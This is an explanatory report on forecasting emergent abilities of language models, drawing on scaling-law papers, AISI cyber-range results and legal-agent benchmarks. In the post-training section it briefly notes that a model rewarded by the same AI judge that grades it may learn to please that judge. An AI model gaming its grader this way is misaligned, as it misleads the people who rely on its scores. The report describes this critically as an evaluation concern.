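Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores no better than guessing, because there is no trend to show how long scores will stay flat. PassUntil gets a signal from such models by letting them try thousands of times. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gets one by training the models further on the task itself.

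They describe emergence with a third kind of curve, which has a kink but no jump:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Performance stays at the floor B until the pretraining loss L falls to the threshold E, then rises linearly with slope A as L falls further. The forecaster has to find E before any model performs above B.

When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of a task, it left the floor at a higher loss, so a weaker model could already do better than guessing. More examples moved the threshold further. They fitted this shift with

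E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when a model would gain the ability without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt and read off the threshold.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on saved copies of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. None of the 3-billion copies did appreciably better than chance on the four chosen benchmarks, while the larger models eventually did. Snell and colleagues fitted only the 3-billion copies and predicted the threshold to within 0.1 units of loss on all four. They then removed the best copies to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), it made useful predictions with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar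 test, it needed about half.

To forecast beyond the models of the time, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never built a Llama 2 that large, so nobody can check the forecast. Using the same conversion from loss to size, an error of 0.1 in the loss would change the estimated size by a factor of between two and three.

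The method predicts where performance starts to climb, but not how steeply. It also predicts across a much smaller increase in compute than forecasts for tasks that models can already do. Snell and colleagues mention that OpenAI had predicted performance on such tasks from models with a thousandth of the compute. They suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, which most legal assignments require. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability it already had.

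### Hinted scaling laws

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) makes the tasks easier instead of changing the models. It gives each model an adjustable amount of help, H, and measures how accuracy rises with H. At H = 0, the test is unchanged. The paper varies the help in three ways.

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30% and has to finish.
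- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words. At H = 0.3 the model sees 30% of them.
- Logit mixing combines the model with a stronger one, the teacher, as they write. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The program adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own and draws the next token from the result.

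For the first two methods, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that a model could not simply copy it.

Suppose a model must choose between a wrong token and the right one. It gives the wrong token a logit of 2 and the right token 0, so on its own it picks the right token 12% of the time. The teacher gives the wrong token 0 and the right token 3. Logit mixing multiplies the teacher's logits by H and adds them to the model's. At H = 0.5, the totals are 2 for the wrong token and 1.5 for the right one, and the chance of picking the right token rises to 38%. At H = 1, the totals are 2 and 3, and the chance is 73%.

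Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers therefore fitted one formula, the joint law, to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the logistic function, and C is the logarithm of training compute or of parameter count. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. F is a floor, so accuracy can stay flat until some threshold and then rise. One unit of help has the same effect as increasing scale by β₂/β₁ factors of ten.

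The next table uses invented figures for a simple case with β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 100%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No help | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10^21 | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 10^22 | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| 10^23 | 50% | 95% | above 99% |

Suppose a forecaster has only the two smallest models and wants to predict the score of the largest. Without help, the smallest model would typically solve none or one of 200 problems and the next about four, too few for a reliable trend. With help, the models' scores can be converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turn an S-curve between 0 and 100% into a straight line. With full help (H = 1), going from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP raises accuracy from 50 to 88%, or 2 units of log-odds. For the smallest model, going from H = 0.5 to H = 1 adds 3 units. At that rate, full help adds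 6 units, as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. The 10^23 model without help should therefore score 50%, the same as the 10^20 model with full help.

The main experiment used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, on 256 problems from GSM8K. Without help, the models' accuracy stayed near zero up to about 10^22 FLOP. The teacher for logit mixing was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the worked solution in its prompt. The joint law, fitted only to models with 10^20 FLOP or less, predicted the 10^23 model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. A standard law fitted to the same models without help gave a forecast 13 points too low, and the forecast was still 12 points too low after models of up to 10^22 FLOP were added to the fit.

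A thousandfold extrapolation from models scoring near zero is far beyond what fine-tuning achieved. Its accuracy depended on training several copies of most Delphi models from different random starting values and averaging their results. With only one copy of each model, the average error over nine forecasts from different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

They also tested four families of finished models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. They had no suitable outside teacher, so they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard law. In the most extreme case, the Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 12% on AIME. A standard law fitted to the two smallest Qwen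 2.5 models had predicted almost 100%, while the hinted forecast was 3 points off.

That comparison somewhat favors hinting, because the standard law was a simple two-parameter curve with almost nothing to fit. PassUntil or fine-tuning would have been a stronger baseline, although hinting did beat a version based on repeated attempts. The individual methods were also less reliable than their average. In long-range forecasts on Delphi, masking gave predictions that were too low and truncation gave predictions that were too high. Logit mixing failed on Qwen 2.5, where smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones because their weaker preferences gave the teacher more influence. Of the model series used, only Delphi was designed for studying scale, and its largest model still solved only about a quarter of the problems, so the forecast was not tested through the steepest part of the curve.

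Even so, the GSM8K result clearly shows an ability that is absent in smaller models, present in a larger one and predictable from the smaller ones. That ability would be emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition but not under the Stanford group's.

Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81% on AIME and tried to recover their true order. One attempt per problem with hints did as well as about five attempts without hints, or about six on Humanity's Last Exam.

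### What a legal version would need

Hinting is worth the effort where small models score near zero, as they do on complete legal memos but not on LegalBench's short questions. It requires at least one good reference answer for every task. For mathematics, van Adrichem and colleagues had other models write ten solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones. On Harvey's benchmark, the best models complete about a quarter of the tasks, so lawyers would have to write or correct most of the answers. If a task has more than one defensible solution, the tester would need a reference answer for each, because otherwise the hints would push every model toward the same solution.

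The answer is also harder to remove from legal reasoning. The solution to the invented lease question could have four sentences: the lease forbids assignment without consent; the buyer acquired the shares, not the lease; the tenant is the same company as before; so the landlord's consent is unnecessary. Deleting the last sentence removes the conclusion, but the third almost reveals it. The tester could measure how much the hints reveal by giving them to a model without the question.

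A long memo has no single answer to delete. A model given half of a perfect Crestview memo could satisfy many of the 57 criteria by copying. It would be better to reveal intermediate work, such as which files matter or where the relevant clauses are, and to grade only what the model still has to do. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model continue from there. For example, an agent might take over after a stronger one has opened the right contracts but not yet assessed any of them.

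The models must also come from one family with a known measure of scale. Open families such as Qwen would work for truncation and masking, which only change the prompt. Logit mixing needs direct access to both models' logits and, in its basic form, a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the student. These requirements rule out most commercial products. Testing at eleven levels of help, as the researchers did for truncation and masking, takes eleven times as many runs as testing at one. A legal tester might use four or five levels and test more tasks instead.

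### A network that no model could break into, until one always could

The most striking recent case of an apparent jump in professional ability comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to compromise without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had 11 such runs and GPT-6.2 Astra had 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

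The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network, that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the terms of hinted scaling laws, that head start was a hint, but its size is unknown.

The difference between Sol and Astra is too large to be luck. Eleven successes in eleven runs put GPT-6 Astra's true success rate above 76%, by the same calculation that gives a bound for zero successes. If Sol had ten attempts, the number AISI has given other models on its earlier ranges, its true rate was below 26%. But all these runs were on one network. They show that Astra can compromise Zero Energy reliably and Sol cannot, and are much weaker evidence of how the two would compare across many different networks.

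None of the tests for a jump works on three models ordered by release date. Success rates of 0, 100 and 100% are as abrupt as a series can be, yet their emergence score is 1.4. Three evenly rising success rates would score 2. Release dates also don't provide a measure of scale for the horizontal axis, and an S-curve and a step both fit the three points perfectly.

Success on Zero Energy is also all-or-nothing, so a model could come close without finishing. A forecaster would therefore look at earlier models' partial progress.

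Models improved substantially on an easier range, The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI scores by the average number of steps completed out of 32. With equal token budgets, that average rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Sol had the best result on this range when AISI tested it, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

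Sol also scored well above zero on other security tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

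Neither model solved any task in FrontierCyber's hardest class. Astra's gains were large, but they started from scores that a forecaster could have used. Going from a success rate below 26% to one above 76% on Zero Energy takes a gain of at least 2.2, about equal to the largest in the table. If Sol's true rate was only 1%, the gain was at least 5.7, and none of these tests would have suggested it.

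AISI's forecasts had already proved too low. It estimates the length of the security tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one, partly because it had few models to fit and only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure further progress.

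The published trends therefore gave reason to expect that the next models would get further into a hard network than Sol did, but not that they would go from no successes to no failures within one generation. Constantin also reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This could be a new kind of ability, or one that the earlier ranges never required, since each had a weak path for the model to find.

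To test whether Astra's result was a jump, AISI could start Sol and older models from several points partway through Zero Energy and record how often each one finishes. If their success rates rose steadily from one model to the next at every starting point, Astra's result would be the top of a steep but continuous curve. If the older models failed even from a late starting point, and Astra did not, a forecast based on partial progress would not have predicted Astra's success.

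## Evidence from repeated training runs and from inside the model

Fitted curves and forecasts show how abruptly scores rise, but not what changed in the model. Researchers come closer to that by training the same model many times to see whether an ability appears in only some copies, or by looking inside a model at the moment an ability appears. Their results are the best evidence that some jumps are real, although most of the models are small and the tasks simple.

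### The same network trained 200 times

A model's parameters start out as random values, and the training text usually arrives in random order. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, so changing the seed gives a new run of the same model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers, which requires a method that works on numbers longer than those in training.

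At the smallest model sizes, every run failed. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The table shows why, using invented figures for a task on which a failed run scores 5% and a successful one 85%.

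| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average of all runs | Most common result | One run per size | Another run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 53% | 85% | 5% | 85% |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 6 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The average rises by 16 points at every step, which obscures the fact that each run either has the ability or lacks it. No run scores 37 or 53%. Using a single run per size exaggerates the effect of scale, because the whole 80-point difference appears between two neighbouring sizes. In the last column, the ability disappears and then returns. Developers usually publish one run per size, so outsiders normally see results like those in the last two columns.

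A few extra runs make it much easier to detect a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. If 40% of runs succeed, three runs have a 28% chance of all succeeding or all failing, which would hide the split. With ten runs, the chance is below 1%.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so it was not an artefact of the metric. An average over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because a failed answer may contain only a few wrong digits. They found a similar split in grammar. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second rule gives correct English for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Among 80 six-layer networks trained on one mix of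 sentences, most applied the correct rule every time, while some always applied the wrong one.

Their experiment with MMLU, a set of exam questions, is closer to professional work. They randomised the top layers of Qwen2.5 models and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, rather than training large models from scratch. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the rate of guessing. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around 25% or higher. The runs near 0% had failed to produce an answer in the required format, so the split reflects whether a model learned how to answer multiple-choice questions and is not evidence that knowledge of law arrives all at once.

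### Average scores vary much less

Repeated training runs of larger models usually get similar benchmark scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation of scores between runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the benchmark. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5% across a set of benchmarks.

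These results limit how much of a large jump on a broad benchmark luck can explain. They don't contradict the split on single tasks, because different runs can reach the same average with different skills. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across runs, except for two whose loss had spiked during training. Yet on two science benchmarks, runs agreed only moderately on individual answers (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5), so two runs with equal scores had often answered different questions correctly.

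Variation can also arise after pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error from the choice of test questions. If a law firm fine-tunes a model once and its score rises by a few points, the firm should repeat the training before attributing the gain to the new data.

### Watching an ability appear

Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues used the same sizes of Pythia, again with ten seeds each, to find out when abilities appear and what changes inside the model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers four simple tasks:

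- copying, where the model sees a string, then the same string without its last token, and must supply that token
- repetition, where it must complete a word that it has already seen in the text
- pattern completion, where it must give the next number in a numbered list
- indirect object identification, where it must work out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them receives something

Each test consists of one prompt with one correct next token. The researchers count a capability as having emerged if the finished model gives that token the highest probability. The point of emergence is the first training step t at which this happens:

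argmax p_t(y | x) = y*

Here x is the prompt, y* is the correct token, and p_t(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to token y at step t. The developers saved copies of the model only at intervals, so the researchers estimate the point as the midpoint between the last copy that fails and the first that succeeds.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned to, but at different times. Larger models learned earlier on average, which explains how a sudden improvement during training can also appear as a sudden improvement with model size. Every Pythia run stops after 143,000 steps. If a small model typically needs 200,000 steps to learn something and a large one needs 50,000, usually only the large model will have learned it by the end of training.

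The probability of the correct token stayed very low until the point of emergence, then rose sharply between two neighbouring copies. Late in training, neighbouring copies are 1,000 steps apart, less than 1% of the run. Probability is a continuous measure, so a strict marking rule can't have produced the jump. But a steady change in the model's preference can still look abrupt when measured as a probability. If the log-odds of the right token over a single rival rise in equal steps, from −6 to −3, 0, 3 and 6, its probability goes from 0.2% to 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. Plotting log-odds or loss for the same copies would show whether the preference itself jumped.

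To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues examined attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head uses weights to set how much information it takes from each earlier token. Before the model learned to copy, two important heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy.

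The researchers then ran a prompt through the first successful copy of the model, recorded each head's attention weights, and put them into the copy saved just before it. They did this one head at a time to find the 16 that helped most, then with those 16 together. The earlier copy now gave the correct token a much higher probability, closing most of the gap between the two copies. It could already use the information and mainly lacked the ability to attend to the right part of the prompt.

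The test was bound to show some gain, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Some evidence suggests that the heads matter more generally. For the 410-million-parameter model, the sets of 16 heads chosen for different copying prompts had six in common on average, and their overlap was almost five times what chance would produce. But the prompts did not all become solvable at the same time, so the score on a copying benchmark with hundreds of prompts would rise more gradually than performance on any single prompt.

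In a cleaner test with artificial data, a small network had to discover which three of 16 input bits each output bit depended on. The jump also appeared in the loss on individual bits, which stayed flat and then fell sharply. When the researchers steered the network's attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once. The task became much harder with more input bits, and at 32, networks made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns.

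Legal work often depends on a few passages in a long file, so the same difficulty might arise there. This is speculative because the artificial tasks involve fixed positions, whereas a lawyer has to find passages by their content. The Pythia models in these experiments are also tiny by current standards, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

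### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known earlier case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence the way it continued before. If a contract has mentioned the "Pinnacle Licence Agreement", an induction head helps the model predict "Licence" the next time it reads "Pinnacle". Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads form during a short phase early in training, when models also become much better at using information from the prompt. The phase did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained on different text also went through it.

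They also compared the model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The predictions got worse where a word was followed by something different from the previous time it appeared. This decline is useful evidence because general improvement would not explain why it occurred exactly where copying misleads.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same coincidence in a small network, where the loss dropped suddenly as the induction circuit formed. Cutting the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output barely changed the trained network's accuracy, so that accuracy depended on the induction heads in the second layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified network, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square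 of the context length.

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples over many passes, and its accuracy on new ones jumps only much later. The induction-head phase has no such delay, and the model improves on training text and new text together. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that saw their data only once and performed poorly for a long time before suddenly mastering a task, while useful internal features built up gradually before the jump. A developer who monitored such features might have some warning of a jump that test scores did not predict.

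Other knowledge grows steadily with scale. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained models of four sizes and tested how well a simple add-on could extract who did what to whom from each model's frozen layers. The scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, were 36.4, 39.6, 43.6 and 44.7%, compared with 24 to 26% for untrained models. The standard deviation across five runs at each size was less than one point. Contract analysis depends on this kind of information, and the scores show neither a jump with scale nor a split between runs.

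### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work out how abruptly learned skills can add up to a smooth pretraining loss. Their quantisation model assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, and the share of predictions that need the k-th skill falls as a power law:

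p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on predictions that need the others. Adding up the shares of those predictions gives a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α), a smooth power law.

In this example, α = 1 and a missing skill adds one unit of loss to each prediction that requires it. About 61% of predictions require the first skill, 15% the second and 0.6% the tenth.

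| Skills learned | Remaining loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Each tenfold increase in skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. Suppose the hundredth skill is recognising a change-of-control clause that never uses the phrase "change of control". Only about one prediction in 16,000 depends on this skill, so learning it lowers the remaining loss by 1%, too little to notice on a chart. But the score on a test made up entirely of such clauses could go from zero to nearly perfect.

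Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks that appeared with different frequencies. The networks mastered each task suddenly, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured this smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on one task.

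The pattern was less clear in real language when Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens fell at one size, but on most it fell at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic, like a trait that depends on one gene, and the second polygenic. A polygenic token might depend on many skills that are each learned abruptly, or the underlying learning might itself be gradual. The loss curves alone aren't enough to tell which is true, and the researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could have been luck. The later work with ten seeds rules out luck for a few skills, including the numbered lists that the 2023 paper identified as a likely quantum.

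The order of learning is also uncertain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which skills are also discrete but are learned with different timing. It seems to match published scaling laws better in one respect, how the gains from more parameters relate to the gains from longer training. Neither model fully describes how real networks scale.

### What happens when legal work combines skills

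A legal assignment needs many skills, and the shape of the curve depends on how they combine. Suppose a test of lease disputes requires ten specialist skills, such as interpreting a break clause or calculating a rent review. Six successive models have learned 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 of them. The next table gives the share of disputes that each model decides correctly in three cases. In the last case, the model must also follow cross-references to the definitions in every dispute, which only the fourth and later models can do.

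| Specialist skills learned | Each dispute needs one | Each dispute needs three | Each needs one, plus cross-references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 29% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each dispute needs only one skill, the average score rises smoothly even when the model learns each skill suddenly. The curve is steeper if each dispute needs three skills, much as it is when a marker requires an answer to meet several criteria. Every dispute needs the skill of following cross-references, so learning it produces a real jump, from 0 to 70%. The jump is large because the fourth model already has most of the specialist skills. There would be no jump if the first model could follow cross-references.

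Minniti and colleagues produced a small version of the third case. Each of 32 artificial tasks needed one private skill and one that other tasks shared. The loss on one task fell to a plateau when the network learned the private skill, then fell again when it learned the shared one.

MMLU may provide a real example. Madaan and colleagues tested their models on the standard version, in which a model chooses a letter, and on a version that compares the probabilities of the answers' full text. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter models averaged 25.9% on the first, about the rate of guessing, and 37.5% on the second. They could identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letters. A 13-billion-parameter model, trained for longer, improved abruptly on the standard version at around 800 billion tokens, both in accuracy and in the probability of the correct answer.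 It had most likely learned to match answers to letters, which every question in that version requires. This is a real new skill, but it would raise a score for law without any new knowledge of law.

The quantisation model suggests that such cases should be uncommon among broad legal skills. If every legal task needs a skill, other writing probably needs it too, so models should learn it early. The exceptions would be skills that are unusually hard to learn, or that are common in the test but rare in the training text, such as choosing the letter of an answer. Following a definition through several amended contracts could be hard enough to be an exception.

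Testing the component skills could give some warning. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple and combined tasks in models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One combined task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", requires both the right verb form and capital letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task became solvable no earlier than its components. Abilities appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Because the researchers recorded only when accuracy passed a fixed threshold, their results show the order of learning but not whether any ability appeared abruptly.

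However, progress on component skills is an imperfect guide to progress on a combined task. Liu and colleagues could predict a combined task's progress quite well from tasks with similar internal representations, but the errors were considerably larger when they used only simple tasks. Combining skills seems to involve something beyond the separate skills. A network can also learn a combined task before its components. When Minniti and colleagues made combined tasks five times as frequent as the simpler tasks they were built from, the networks learned most of the combined tasks first. A model trained on thousands of finished lease reviews might likewise learn to produce reviews before it could pass a test of each step.

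No published study seems to have tested any of this directly on realistic legal, medical or security work, either with repeated training runs or by tracking component skills across scale. Two legal papers come closest. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang and Gray, 2025) divided the task of distinguishing one court case from another into three stages. The models did well at identifying differences and scored 65 to 92% at analysing how those differences support an argument, but they scored only 11 to 34% on the final integrated analysis. That fits the idea that combining skills is hard, but the study did not compare models by scale. *JPO* (2026) followed a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to predict criminal judgments. Valid formatting and rough predictions improved first, during training on worked examples. Sentence predictions and consistency between the steps improved mainly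 during later reinforcement learning. This shows the order in which one model learned these skills after pretraining, but it does not show a threshold.

A direct test would be affordable with a small open model. Researchers could continue its training on legal text with ten different seeds, save copies at short intervals, and record the probability of the correct answer to each question. If a shared skill caused a jump, many questions would improve together within each run, but the timing would differ between runs. If the skills were independent, the questions would improve one by one and the average would rise smoothly in every run.

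## Ruling out other causes of a jump

A jump can pass every test described so far and still be unrelated to scale. It may come from a better harness, different post-training, a more detailed prompt, more computation per answer, or test questions that leaked into the training text.

### The harness

An agent can lose marks for reasons unrelated to its legal skill. Vals AI reports fixing such faults in Harvey's harness for its current version of the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Before the fixes, a run failed if the documents overflowed the model's context window, and it ended if the model paused without declaring that it had finished. A memo saved under a shorthand folder name might never reach the judges. A capable model could score zero for any of these reasons, and a newer model that happened to avoid the fault would seem to have gained an ability.

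A 2026 student project at Stanford University measured how much a harness can add to a model's performance. The students ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 188 LAB tasks in Harvey's plain harness. They then built a legal harness that classifies the assignment, ties each finding to a source document, makes the model fill in structured notes before drafting, and has it repair faulty parts. The model's weights stayed the same. For comparison, they ran the much stronger GPT-5.5 in both harnesses.

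| Criterion pass rate | Plain harness | Legal harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.29% | 69.14% | +28.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.48% | 75.63% | −9.85 |
| Gap between the models | 45.19 | 6.49 | |

The small model's gain is far too large to be noise. The students' standard error is under half a point, assuming all 11,151 criteria are independent, and would rise to only about 1.2 points if results within a task had a correlation of 0.1.

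A claim of emergence depends on the gap between models, which is 45 points in one harness and 6 in the other. The students developed the legal harness through about 200 rounds of automated search on the small model, so it probably compensates for that model's weaknesses and hinders a model that plans well on its own.

Another harness helped strong models much more than a weaker one. In Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, the agent reads one document at a time and regularly writes a memo that replaces the earlier conversation. This raised the criterion pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 by 5 to 7 points and multiplied their all-pass rates by 2.6 and 3.7. Qwen3.5-27B gained very little, apparently because its memos left out important facts. A modest difference in note-taking can therefore look like a threshold in legal ability when models are tested in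 such a harness.

Harness effects also complicate comparisons on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor with long professional tasks in simulated workplaces. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that the open model Kimi K3 scored 58.8% on the corporate-law tasks in Mercor's harness and 67.5% in Harvey's. Harvey reports that the same switch changed Claude Fable 5's score by +7.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −4.2%.

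Evaluators can check whether a jump depends on the harness by running the older and newer models in the same harness, then repeating the comparison in a harness of a different design. If the jump appears in only one harness, it comes from the combination of model and harness.

### Post-training

Post-training can change what a model does with its knowledge without making the model larger. Harvey and Baseten, a company that runs AI models, trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning, using a judge's marks on LAB tasks as the reward. After 40 training steps, its criterion pass rate on held-out tasks had risen from 42.5% to 63.0%. It made 67% fewer keyword searches and read over 20% more text per task, having learned to read most documents in full, as stronger models already did.

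The Stanford students obtained a similar result. Reinforcement learning raised their model's score in the plain harness from 40.29% to 67.49%, almost as much as the legal harness had. The same AI judge supplied the rewards and the final marks, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. No version of the model completed any of the 188 tasks, which puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on its true all-pass rate. Training and a better harness closed much of the gap on individual criteria, but the model still could not reliably complete a whole assignment.

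Larger models can improve in this way too. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that post-training raised the share of criteria met by GLM-5.1, an open model, from 85.3% to 91.3%, putting it ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at high settings. On a chart of scores by release date, this gain would look like a new generation of model.

Harvey and the AI company Fireworks trained Kimi K3 further on about 1,750 tasks resembling LAB's to produce Harvey's own model, Tenet. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. The training reward combined the share of criteria satisfied, the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for perfect work. Because the bonus directly rewards meeting every criterion, the all-pass rate may rise faster than the general quality of the work.

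Results on other tests suggest that the improvement was uneven. On a LAB extension for contract work, the gain was 2 points, or one task out of 50. On the hard questions of PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is not a significant difference. Harvey reports substantial gains on APEX-Agents and on a contract negotiation test, neither of which it used in training. But it ran Tenet on APEX-Agents in its own harness and used Mercor's published scores for the other models. Tenet's score should therefore be compared with the 67.5% that Kimi K3 scored in Harvey's harness, not with the published 58.8%.

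Harvey also reported in November 2026 that a further-trained version of Muse Spark Open passed every criterion on 30.3% of tasks. Vals AI had scored the original model at 25.0% on October 30. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of the further training, because the two scores seem to come from different set-ups. Vals AI averages two judges' scores over 120 tasks, so its results are multiples of 1/240, none of which rounds to 30.3%.

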